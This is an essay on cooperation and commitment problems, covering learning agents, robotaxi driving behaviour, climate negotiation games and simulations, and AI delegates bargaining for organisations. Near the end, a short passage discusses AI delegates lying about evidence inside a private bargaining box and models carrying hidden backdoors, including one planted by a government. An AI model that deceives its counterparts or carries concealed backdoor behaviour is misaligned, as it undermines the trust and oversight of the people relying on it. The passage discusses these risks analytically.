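Learners can also learn to cooperate by watching others instead of risking the first move themselves. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained learners on a grid version of the Stag Hunt, and none of the pairs learned to hunt the stag on their own. Learners that saw a moderate number of examples from stag hunters often learned to, and could then cooperate with a hunter they had never met.

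When the full penalty for collisions applied from the start of training in the traffic experiment, the drivers tended to learn never to move, which resembles the freezing robot. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to raise the penalty gradually over the first half of training.

Real traffic is harder in two ways. The simulated drivers had no reason to depart from their convention, whereas a real driver often gains by pushing in. Each simulated group also had a single convention, while a real city has commuters, tourists, taxi drivers and cyclists with different habits. Lerer and Peysakhovich mention the first problem as a direction for later work.

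### How people treat courteous machines

Even if a car has learned the local convention, people may not apply it to machines. Karpus and colleagues tested whether people cooperate with an artificial agent as they would with a person. They reported results from 604 participants in the United States in 2021 and later repeated the experiment with 600 in Japan. Each participant played one round of one of two games for small amounts of money.

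In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If the second player returns the trust, both get 70 points, but if the second player betrays it, they get 100 and the first player gets nothing. The other game was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants knew whether they faced a person or an AI agent, and the agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

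| | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, second player in the Trust game** | 75% | 34% |
| **Japan, second player in the Trust game** | 66% | 56% |
| **United States, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 49% | 36% |
| **Japan, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 41% | 42% |

The second players in the Trust game already knew that the first player had trusted them, so fear of betrayal can't explain why Americans cooperated so much less with the agent. Most of them took the extra money. In both games, Americans who had exploited an AI agent reported an average guilt of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 for Japanese participants who had done the same.

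Karpus and colleagues' figures support the claim that this kind of exploitation is less common in Japan than in the United States, but not their conclusion that it is absent there. Japanese second players cooperated 10 percentage points less with the agent than with a person, and the sample was too small to distinguish a modest difference from chance. Among people who expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was also too uncertain to confirm.

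Games like these can isolate a motive because they vary only the kind of co-player. But nobody in them risks injury, a fine or a confrontation with an angry driver. The description of the agent also didn't mention anyone who would lose money if it did badly, whereas a robotaxi that has to brake may have a passenger who is late for work. People might be kinder to the car for that reason. They might also be less kind, since a robotaxi will almost certainly brake for them and won't chase them. Only observations of real traffic can show which effect is stronger.

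If American drivers treat automated cars the way Americans treated the agent, a car that always gives way will wait more than its share. A company could make its cars pushier to cope with this, but it might find the change unnecessary in Japan because drivers there don't cause the same problem.

### Assertive robotaxis

Waymo has moved away from very cautious driving. In SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), the company's David Margines said that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what other people on the road expect. He also said that adding more human behaviour had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, another Waymo manager, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt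 traffic, and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

Assertive driving can mean following local norms or breaking useful rules, and reports about Waymo's cars describe both. *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (electrive, 2025) lists quicker overtaking and less hesitation, but also illegal U-turns, rolling stops and hard acceleration at pedestrian crossings. One pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

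Crash records suggest that too much caution was the more common fault in Waymo's cars. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, someone else ran into a Waymo. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 cases, including 24 at stop signs or traffic lights and six while it was yielding. When a Waymo did contribute to a crash, it had usually stopped where it shouldn't have.

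These figures come from Waymo's own reports to the regulator. They don't show that full stops cause rear-end crashes, since drivers also rear-end stopped cars driven by humans.

Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) reports that Waymo estimates its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and that an independent insurance institute found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that police record. But neither figure separates the effect of assertive driving from that of better sensors or constant attention. Testing Margines's claim would require comparing the cautious and assertive versions on the same streets.

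Crash figures also leave out many failures of coordination. Streetsblog USA mentions cars that block bicycle lanes or pass school buses. It also says that in July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Later that month, the regulator said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

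Many of these failures happen when the usual rules stop applying. During a large power cut in San Francisco in 2025, driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) reports that Waymo has had to fix cars that drove into motorway construction zones and across flooded roads. As Waymo expanded in Dallas, videos showed its cars stopping in oncoming traffic or near railway tracks, according to CBS News' *Waymo riders defend robotaxis as new incidents raise safety questions in Dallas*. Waymo said these were controlled stops with no riders on board.

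### Who bears the risk of a probe

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a motorway near San Francisco while they cleared debris. A driverless Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Brian Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how an officer swerved into the gap to block the car, which then stayed in line. In ordinary congestion, edging towards a gap may show whether another driver will let the car in. Here the officers had to improvise a manoeuvre to stop it, and they had no contact with Waymo before or after.

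In the postal swap, a trader who sends the first parcel risks only their own goods. A car that edges out puts other people at risk too, including cyclists and pedestrians, who have less protection than its passengers. These people haven't agreed to take part, and most of the benefit goes to the passengers and the company. Sadigh's probe is also most dangerous when the other driver is distracted, which is what it is meant to detect.

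Even if the expected loss from each probe is limited, a fleet makes so many probes that the total loss can be large. Suppose that one nudge in a million causes a crash, and that a fleet nudges once every ten miles. Over 100 million miles, which Waymo probably exceeded in the seven months that Understanding AI studied, the fleet would make ten million nudges and cause about ten crashes. That might still be acceptable if waiting caused more crashes than it prevented, but the people hit might not be those who would otherwise have been hurt.

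Companies can reduce the risk without giving up probes. A car can make its first movement small and early, while the other driver still has plenty of room to stop even if they notice late. If nobody reacts, it can retreat, as Sadigh's car did. It can also learn what is customary by watching traffic before it probes, and avoid probing where a misunderstanding would be serious, such as near a school or a police operation.

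Clear information about how the cars behave would also spare other road users some guesswork. Streetsblog USA's opinion piece proposes that companies publish a plain-language account of how their cars behave around first responders, school buses, cyclists and blocked lanes. It also proposes that they show regulators that a car can recognise unfamiliar situations, fall back on a safe action and let authorised people intervene. To be useful, the public account would have to describe specific behaviour that anyone on the street can check, such as "waits until you have cleared the crossing", rather than use vague phrases like "drives assertively".

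## Climate negotiation: cooperation among many states

Nobody can fine a government for missing its climate target. Each state pays for its own emission cuts, but nearly 200 states share the benefit of slower warming. Cuts are therefore contributions to a public good, like the neighbours' payments into a common pot.

### Why reciprocity weakens in large groups

Suppose states play the neighbours' game repeatedly. Each state has 10 units per round, the pot still doubles, and everyone gets an equal share. With four states, one that stops contributing gains 5 in that round. If one other state retaliates by keeping its own 10 in the next round, the free-rider loses 5, which cancels the gain. With 200 states, the free-rider gains 9.9 and loses only 0.1 if one other state retaliates.

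| Number of states | Free-rider's gain in one round | What one retaliator costs the free-rider | Retaliators needed to cancel the gain | Chance that nobody fails to pay by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 96% |
| **20** | 9 | 1 | 9 | 82% |
| **200** | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99 | 13% |

Retaliation also hurts states that did nothing wrong. If 99 states withhold their payments to punish one free-rider, the 100 states that kept paying also lose 9.9 each. The last column assumes that each state has a 1% chance of failing to pay by accident. If every state pays only as long as all the others do, a group of four will usually get through a round without an accident that stops the payments, but a group of 200 usually won't.

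Real states differ greatly in size, which makes the problem somewhat easier. A deal among a few large emitters can cover a large share of total emissions, and each of them can see and respond to what the others do. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) describes growing interest in such small agreements as preparation for the annual UN conferences. Most experts it cites think the small and UN negotiations can work together.

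### Groups that must reach a target

In the neighbours' game, each extra payment does the same amount of good. Climate damage may instead jump once warming passes some threshold, so cuts that fall just short would achieve much less than cuts that are just large enough. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups would reach a target when missing it was likely to hurt everyone.

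*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment, describes its rules. Each group had six people, who received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which needed to reach €120 by the end. If the group succeeded, the players kept whatever they hadn't paid in, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it failed, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

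Most groups missed the target. Even when failure carried a 90% risk, only about half succeeded.

The failures at a 10% risk of loss are easy to defend, because a player who pays an equal share of €20 keeps €20, while one who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps €36 on average. At 50%, the two options are worth the same on average. At 90%, paying nothing in a failed group leaves €4 on average, so the groups that failed missed a clear mutual gain.

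They probably failed because the game resembles a Stag Hunt with six hunters. If the other five will pay €100 between them, your €20 secures the target and is well worth paying. If they will pay less than €80, even your maximum of €40 can't reach the target, and you do better to keep your money.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when the groups were culturally mixed. The messages had no effect on committed free-riders, but they helped cooperative players to keep contributing after the group had fallen behind. This suggests that negotiators may achieve more by encouraging willing states than by trying to persuade unwilling ones.

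### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Players in these games knew the target exactly, but governments don't know how much warming would trigger a disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that this kind of uncertainty was enough to destroy cooperation.

In the experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to contribute.

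In the simplest version, every player lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. In other versions, players were uncertain about the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both. A computerised spinning wheel chose the uncertain values after everyone had contributed.

| | Chips pledged, group average | Chips contributed, group average | Groups that avoided the loss |
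|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything known** | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **Size of loss uncertain** | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Threshold uncertain** | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Both uncertain** | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold roughly halved contributions, even though players pledged slightly more. Both times a group failed to reach a known threshold, a single player had contributed far less than promised.

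The reason is how much one more chip is worth to its buyer. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players will contribute 135. Your 15 chips cost €6 and save you €15, so you want to contribute as long as you trust the others to do so. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to you. With the €0.05 that every chip pays you, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to you and €2 to the group, but costs you €1. This uncertainty turns the game from a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If all ten players contributed everything they could, each would end up €14 better off than if nobody contributed, but no player has a selfish reason to contribute that much.

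A narrower range would restore that reason. With these payoffs, the last chip is worth its price to the buyer if the range is less than about 16 chips wide, for example from 143 to 157. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Better climate science would therefore help cooperation only if it could locate the threshold quite precisely, and they doubt that it can.

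According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, later experiments confirmed that cooperation collapses when the threshold is uncertain, but found that people still cooperate more when they fear an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

The pattern resembles what governments did at Copenhagen in 2009, when they endorsed a 2°C limit on warming and pledged emissions cuts that were almost certain to be too small to meet it. However, students who risk a few euros in an afternoon are very different from governments that make policy over decades.

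### Moving first

A state that wants to break this pattern can cut its emissions first to see whether others follow. In a group of 20, if only one state pays in 10, it gets back 1 and loses 9. It breaks even if ten states pay, including itself, and gains 10 per round if everyone pays.

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, and the first mover will stop after one round if nobody follows. The first mover loses 9 in round one, then gains 90 if all the others follow from round two onwards, so moving first is worthwhile if the chance of that response is above 10%. A state can risk less by starting with 1 unit, which loses it only 0.9, but others may learn little about its intentions from such a small contribution.

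Other states' responses are also hard to interpret. A government that builds solar farms after its neighbour's announcement may be responding to the neighbour or to the low price of solar panels. Promises are even weaker evidence of cooperation. When students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment faced an uncertain threshold, at least three quarters of them contributed less than they had pledged. A first mover should therefore judge other states by what they build and how much fossil fuel they burn.

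Conditional pledges reduce the exposure further. A state might promise to pay 10 if at least ten of the other 19 do the same, much as US states join the National Popular Vote compact. It then pays nothing until there are enough partners to make payment worthwhile. Some partners may still break their promises, but regular review limits this danger by showing each state what the others have done before it decides on its next step. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set their own targets, report on their progress and submit new targets every five years. A state that finds others free-riding can respond in its next target instead of carrying on unchanged for decades.

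**A unilateral cut can backfire.** In the €120 game, a player who announces a contribution of €40 allows the other five to pay €16 each instead of €20. The total stays the same, and the generous player pays more of it. The total can even fall if a state gives away cuts it could have traded. Suppose two states can each cut 10 units and would agree to match each other unit for unit, for a total of 20. If one of them first cuts 4 units unconditionally, it has only 6 left to offer. The other may then match just those 6, for a total of 16. A first mover can avoid this by keeping a substantial part of its cuts conditional.

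Evidence on how states react to leadership is thin. Gosnell and Tavoni mention that many people interpret a joint announcement by the United States and China as an attempt to spur less motivated countries. That may be right, but nobody can observe what the other countries would have done without the announcement.

### Disputes over fairness

States can fail to agree even when all of them want a deal and trust each other to keep it. Suppose a rich state and a poor one must cut 12 units of emissions between them to avoid a disaster that would cost each 15. Each unit costs the rich state 2 and the poor state 1, because the rich state has already made its cheapest cuts. The table shows how much better off each state would be than if the disaster happened.

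| | Rich state cuts | Poor state cuts | Rich state gains | Poor state gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest total cost** | 0 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| **Equal gains** | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| **Equal cuts** | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| **Lowest total cost, and the rich state pays the poor one 6** | 0 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

Both states gain under every rule in the table. But if the rich state insists on the lowest total cost and the poor one insists on equal gains, the rich state offers no cut and the poor one offers a cut of 8. Together they fall 4 short, even though each can sincerely believe it has offered its fair share.

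*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls this problem normative disagreement, meaning that the parties disagree about which principle to use when choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. It represents each principle as a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the parties together. A function that adds the two gains ranks the first row above the next two, while one that counts only the smaller gain favours the second row. The paper's main concern is that machines acting for different people may follow incompatible norms, which it compares to disputes over fairness in climate policy.

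The last row shows why money matters so much in climate talks. The poor state makes all the cuts because it can make them more cheaply, and the payment leaves both states better off than they would be with equal gains and no payment. But the states may then disagree about the size of the payment. A poor state that blames the problem on the rich state's past emissions may ask for 12, the full cost of the cuts. That would leave the rich state with a gain of 3, which is still better than no deal. Commitment is also a problem, because the poor state may doubt that the rich state will pay after the cuts are made, and the rich state may doubt that the poor state will make the cuts after being paid. Paying in instalments reduces both risks.

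Unequal wealth creates similar disputes in the laboratory. In one version of the €120 game, the six players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. Equal payments of €20 would take everything from the poorest player and leave the richest with €40. If everyone paid half, the poorest would keep €10 and the richest €30. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, another study of the game, refers in its subtitle to "the disproportionate contributions of the poor", so a group may reach its target without sharing the cost in a way most people would call fair.

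### Simulated negotiations

Researchers can use a simulation to rerun a climate summit under different rules, which negotiators can't do in real life. The RICE-N simulation, first released in 2022, represents the world as 27 regions, each run by a program that learns from experience. It builds on RICE, the economist William Nordhaus's older model of how regional economies and the climate affect each other. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of RICE-N.

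*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how it works. Each step represents five years.

1. The regions negotiate under a fixed set of rules, called a protocol.
2. Each region decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and what tariffs to charge.
3. The model calculates the effects on output, trade and temperature.
4. Each region receives a reward that rises with its people's consumption. Over many simulated histories, training adjusts the programs to earn more.

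Zhang and colleagues compare two negotiation protocols with a baseline of no negotiation. Under Bilateral Negotiation, each region offers every other region an emissions cut of its own and asks for one in return. Each region must then make the largest cut in any accepted proposal it made or received. Under Basic Club, regions propose a minimum level of cuts, those that accept form a club, and members charge tariffs on goods from regions that do less. *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023) describes an early version in which a club at level 9 on the model's scale would charge a region at level 7 a tariff of at least 3.

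Both protocols significantly reduced warming for a small loss of production, and the regions shared the cost of cuts more equally than they did without negotiation. According to the survey, a club enforced by tariffs also sustained itself in the cases tested.

Results from the original version are a reason for caution. In one test in *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (2023), negotiation reduced warming from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees but also lowered the regions' total reward from 165.5 to 152.9. In further tests with different settings for labour and technology, every region did worse with negotiation than without it. By the model's scoring, these agreements did not benefit every region, so self-interested regions would have had no reason to sign them.

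Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, explain that such agreements came about because there were so many proposals that at least one was likely to require a large cut. The software then enforced that cut by blocking any action that broke the agreement. The protocol gave better results after one round of training than after many, so the programs' learning can't have produced the cuts.

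Tariffs didn't work as a threat either. They lowered the reward of the region imposing them by up to 6.5% and left the target's unchanged. Climate damage gave the programs little reason to cut emissions, since it took only about 8.5% of output even if nobody cut. Renting and colleagues extended the simulation to 300 years, which raised the damage to about 22%, but the programs still cut no more. Two of these critics later helped write the 2025 version. If tariffs do sustain the clubs in that version, they must now hurt the regions they target.

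*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) simulates four identical countries that make decisions for every year from 2016 to 2085. They can strike bilateral deals on methane, and a country that does less than it agreed pays a fixed penalty. The table gives the range over three training runs at each penalty level. The total cost includes climate damage and climate policy but not the penalties, and lower is better.

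| Penalty | Total cost to the four countries | Peak warming | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 88.2–89.5 | 1.54–1.56°C | Not binding |
| **Low** | 85.1–85.9 | 1.47–1.48°C | Countries broke 5–15 of 69 |
| **Medium** | 85.3–85.6 | 1.47°C | Countries kept all of them |
| **High** | 85.7–88.5 | 1.47–1.48°C | Countries kept them but promised less |

If all four countries had made the same fixed effort every year, the total would have been 87.1. Promises without a penalty did worse, because each country could gain by doing less while the others carried on. A low or medium penalty solved most of the problem. A high penalty made countries wary of promising much, and in at least one run they agreed to nothing. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present this as a demonstration of a method, and the differences in warming are less than a tenth of a degree. But the tension between strict enforcement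 and ambitious promises is plausible, and it was not programmed in.

Learned agents remain poor stand-ins for governments. They can practise the same century thousands of times, while a government gets one attempt and may lose an election halfway through. All the regions in RICE-N also share one neural network, so they respond to similar circumstances in the same way, which real governments often don't. The model in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives all regions a shared reward, so they have no conflicting interests to bargain over. Language models could add realistic argument, and *Artificial Utopia* (2025) mentions that researchers have used them to study climate negotiations. It also questions whether they can represent changing values, because they learn from the text of particular present-day cultures. Such simulations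 are most useful for finding loopholes in a proposed agreement before real states find them.

### Clubs and common commitments

Nordhaus proposed climate clubs in 2015 as a remedy for free-riding. Members cut emissions by an agreed amount and charge tariffs on imports from outsiders. In the 20-state game, a free-rider saves 9 per round. If each member's tariffs cost an outsider 1, a state is better off joining a club of ten members, but better off staying out of a club of three. A club therefore turns the public goods game into a Stag Hunt, in which each state wants to join if enough others do.

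Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions for this reason and cite the precedent of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that did not take part. Carbon is harder to handle this way because almost every traded product involves some emissions. Tariffs can also hurt the members that charge them, and RICE-N's developers, cited in the survey, warn that a uniform tariff could act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless they receive money or technology in return. Dai (2023), in *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations*, suggests starting with existing trade groups, which would avoid the difficulty of finding a new club's first members.

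A common reciprocal commitment works without tariffs. Every state proposes a level of effort, and all commit to the lowest level proposed. In the public goods game, when everyone pays the same amount, each gets back twice what they paid. Proposing the full 10 is then the best choice, because raising your proposal leaves you better off if it is the lowest and makes no difference if somebody else's is lower. A state can't gain by proposing little while the others do more, as it can when each state sets its own target. The common level could be a minimum carbon price, which governments can compare more easily than dozens of national plans.

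The weakness of this rule is that the least willing state sets the level for all. If one oil exporter proposes zero, everyone commits to zero. Equal effort may also be unfair to poorer states, which would reopen the dispute about payments. The rule gives states a reason to make commitments, but someone still has to enforce them.

Clubs are better at enforcement than common commitments, but worse at getting states to propose ambitious cuts. Willing states could combine the two by agreeing on a common level of commitment and charging tariffs on imports from the rest. The club would still need enough members at the start for the tariffs to matter.

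### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe the Paris Agreement, which uses neither design, as a system of pledges and reviews that relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity instead of central sanctions. Its members also make decisions by consensus at their conferences, so a few determined objectors can block a text that almost everyone else would accept.

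The latest conference, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that talks overran by almost 50 hours. The main dispute was over whether to reaffirm the promise from COP28 in Dubai to move away from fossil fuels. The final draft of the Antalya Pact acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C, but it promoted carbon capture and didn't mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected.

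Accounts differ on who prevented a compromise. Sources in the conference presidency told Hürriyet Daily News (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*) that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The EU said publicly that the text ignored the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments. According to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, it also rejected the argument that consensus could justify a weak result. That can be a reasonable position for a party that expects to negotiate again next year, since accepting a weak text now may make a stronger one harder to get.

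States did reach narrower agreements. The presidency counted 36 agreed agenda items, and Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reported 46 decisions. The decisions include rules for international carbon markets and a new board for the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries prepare for climate change. Many commit states to further talks instead of action. Libnanews' *COP31* examined the decisions in the UN register and found that those on finance set a work programme and deadlines but no new sum to pay.

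Talks on emission cuts produced no decision. According to the Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft (Down To Earth, *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*, 2026). Governments had promised a year earlier to triple adaptation finance by 2035, and that promise still stands. But they couldn't agree on the starting figure to triple, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether they have kept it. New pledges to the Adaptation Fund came to about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029.

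The Paris Agreement remains in force without the pact, and states can still raise their own targets or form smaller groups without waiting for consensus. The next full conference, COP32, is due to open in Addis Ababa on 8 November 2027.

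## Organisations and the machines that negotiate for them

A government that signs a climate agreement makes a promise on behalf of ministries, companies and later governments that took no part in the talks. Smaller organisations have the same difficulty. A company may have thousands of members who want different things, it can act only through delegates, and the people who run it today may be gone before it has to keep its promises.

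An organisation may not have consistent preferences for a delegate to act on. Suppose three directors must decide whether to settle a lawsuit, take it to trial or drop it. The first director's order of preference is to settle, go to trial, then drop the case. The second's is to go to trial, drop it, then settle. The third's is to drop it, settle, then go to trial. Two of the three would rather settle than go to trial, two would rather go to trial than drop the case, and two would rather drop it than settle. Whichever option the company's lawyer picks, a majority of the board would have preferred a different one.

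Changes of leadership make an organisation's promises less valuable. Suppose a customer asks a supplier to spend 10 on new machinery and promises in return to pay 3 a year for five years. The supplier would end up 5 ahead if the customer kept the promise. But if there is a 25% chance at the end of each year that a new chief executive will cancel the deal, the expected payments come to only about 9.2, and the supplier should refuse even if the current chief executive is honest.

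### Four ways a delegate can matter

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes exactly what can go wrong when machines act for people. In a delegation game, each principal (the party whose interests are at stake) has one delegate, and only the delegates act. Every outcome has a payoff for each principal and each delegate, and a delegate's payoff may differ from its principal's.

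In the main example, two automated cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is faster, but either road is worse if both cars take it. The table shows the cars' own payoffs.

| | Other car takes the motorway | Other car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **You take the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **You take the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If a passenger would rather see the sea, a car with these payoffs has the wrong goal. But suppose the payoffs match what both passengers want. Each car still does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took turns on the beach road, each would average 4.

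Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

- **Individual alignment** compares a delegate's preferences with its principal's. The formula first shifts and rescales both sets of payoffs, so it makes no difference whether someone counts in pounds or pence. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0.
- **Individual capability** is how close a delegate comes to its best reply, judged by its own payoffs. If the other car takes the beach road, a car can get anything from 0 to 6, and one that averages 5.4 has a capability of 0.9.
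- **Collective alignment** is how closely each delegate's preferences match the combined payoff of all the delegates. On the scale used in the paper's experiments, the Prisoner's Dilemma scores about 0.11 and the Stag Hunt about 0.33.
- **Collective capability** is how far the delegates get from the worst equilibrium towards the best achievable total. Two flawless players who average 2 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the worst equilibrium gives 1 and the best total gives 3, score 0.5.

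These four can vary independently, so you could know that two delegates are loyal and clever and still have no idea how well they will work together.

Traders sometimes do better with delegates that aren't fully loyal to them. Suppose each trader in the postal swap uses a delegate that cares equally about both traders. Its individual alignment is only about 0.47. Sending the goods raises the traders' combined payoff by 2 whatever the other delegate does, so both delegates send them and each trader gets 3, compared with 1 if both delegates were perfectly faithful. The arrangement won't last, though, if either trader can switch to a faithful delegate and get 4. Economists study such choices as strategic delegation, but Sourbut and colleagues mostly leave them aside.

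### Faithful, able delegates and a poor result

The postal swap involves a sharp conflict of interest. Delegates can do even worse when their principals want nearly the same thing.

Suppose two firms plan a joint project, and each firm's delegate names a size for it, from 2 to 100. The project will be as large as the smaller figure, and each firm earns that amount. If the figures differ, the firm that named the smaller one also saves 2 in setup costs, which the other firm pays. This game has the same structure as the economist Kaushik Basu's well-known Traveller's Dilemma.

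If both delegates say 100, each firm earns 100. But a delegate that expects the other to say 100 can earn its firm 101 by saying 99. The other delegate can work this out and say 98, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to say 2. Neither delegate can then do better for its firm, since naming a higher figure would earn the firm 0.

The firms' interests barely conflict. Their collective alignment is above 0.9 on the same scale as before, and rises to about 0.99 if the range goes up to 1,000. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when delegates are perfectly faithful, play perfectly and have almost identical interests, the only equilibrium can lose nearly everything there was to gain. Real negotiators might not follow the reasoning to that equilibrium, since it requires the same long chain of assumptions as defecting from the start in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

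Their main theorem limits the principals' loss by adding up the contributions from disloyalty, individual mistakes and failure to work together, plus a correction for differences of scale. When the delegates are faithful and flawless and share their principals' scale, it reduces to:

average loss ≤ (1 − collective capability) × (best average payoff − average payoff in the worst equilibrium)

In the joint project, the last bracket is 100 − 2 = 98. Each firm can lose up to 98 if the delegates have no collective capability, and up to 9.8 if their collective capability is 0.9.

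Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is, in general, necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. That is slightly too strong. The traders with kind delegates did well without perfect alignment. The paper's proofs also show that perfect delegates may not reach the highest total. If one firm's delegate counts each pound as ten points and the other's counts it as one, delegates that maximise their combined points will favour the first firm. Neither firm could then gain without the other losing, but a different deal might have been worth more in total.

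Small mistakes can also do far more harm when several players interact than when someone acts alone. In some games, the players would get their ideal result at equilibrium, but tiny departures from best play are enough to bring them close to the worst one. In many other games, small mistakes do much less harm.

In simulations of small random games, the principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy when there are only about ten possible outcomes. The games were abstract, with one delegate per principal, and did not include disagreements within an organisation. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that models of mixed human and machine populations usually treat the machines as independent, although many may belong to one company. They list as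 an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

### Bargaining in a sealed box

Collective capability measures how well delegates work together, whatever method they use. One method is to let them share information that their principals would normally keep secret. Bargaining often reveals private information that the other side can exploit, so people hold it back, stall, or spend resources to show resolve. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe suggests putting two AI delegates in a box where they can bargain freely. Only a proposed deal, or a statement that there is none, leaves the box.

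In the earlier lawsuit, the claimant had an 80% chance of winning and wanted at least 70, but the defendant assumed even odds and would pay no more than 60. Suppose the claimant has a document that proves the case but doesn't want to show it, because the defendant's lawyers could then prepare an answer. Inside the box, the claimant's delegate can show the document. The defendant's delegate now expects a trial to cost 90, and the two can settle at 80. If they fail to agree, the defendant never finds out what the document said.

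The box makes it safer to tell the truth, but it doesn't stop anyone from lying. A claimant with a weak case could send in a delegate that falsely claims to have a document, so the delegates need some way to check evidence inside the box. The result also reveals information about the other side. A defendant whose own delegate recommends paying 80 can infer that the claimant's case is strong, refuse the deal and prepare harder for trial. The two sides may therefore have to agree in advance to accept the result.

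Delegates could catch more lies if they could read each other's internal workings, but Dafoe doubts that this would solve the problem. A bargainer has little reason to allow inspection, since the other side might learn the lowest offer it would accept. An inspector who missed a hidden backdoor could also misread everything else.

A backdoor may also have an innocent purpose. Wiblin suggests that a government might plant one in its own models so that they misbehave if another country steals and runs them. Finding a backdoor would then not prove bad faith, but a negotiating partner might be unable to tell what it was for. Inspection should still catch crude cheating, and it seems most useful where the stakes are too low to justify hiding anything elaborate.

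### Promises that outlast the people who make them

A cancellation fee would make the deal worthwhile for the supplier. If the customer has to pay 1.3 to cancel, the supplier's expected income rises to just over 10, which covers the cost of the machinery. The fee works even if the leadership changes, because the organisation has to pay it whoever is in charge.

Machines will need something similar, but Wiblin is sceptical of plans that depend on it. He says people who worry about advanced AI often conclude that we need to solve the commitment problem, which humanity has failed to do throughout its history. Dafoe agrees that nobody should count on a solution, but he thinks AI might get us much closer to one than we expect.

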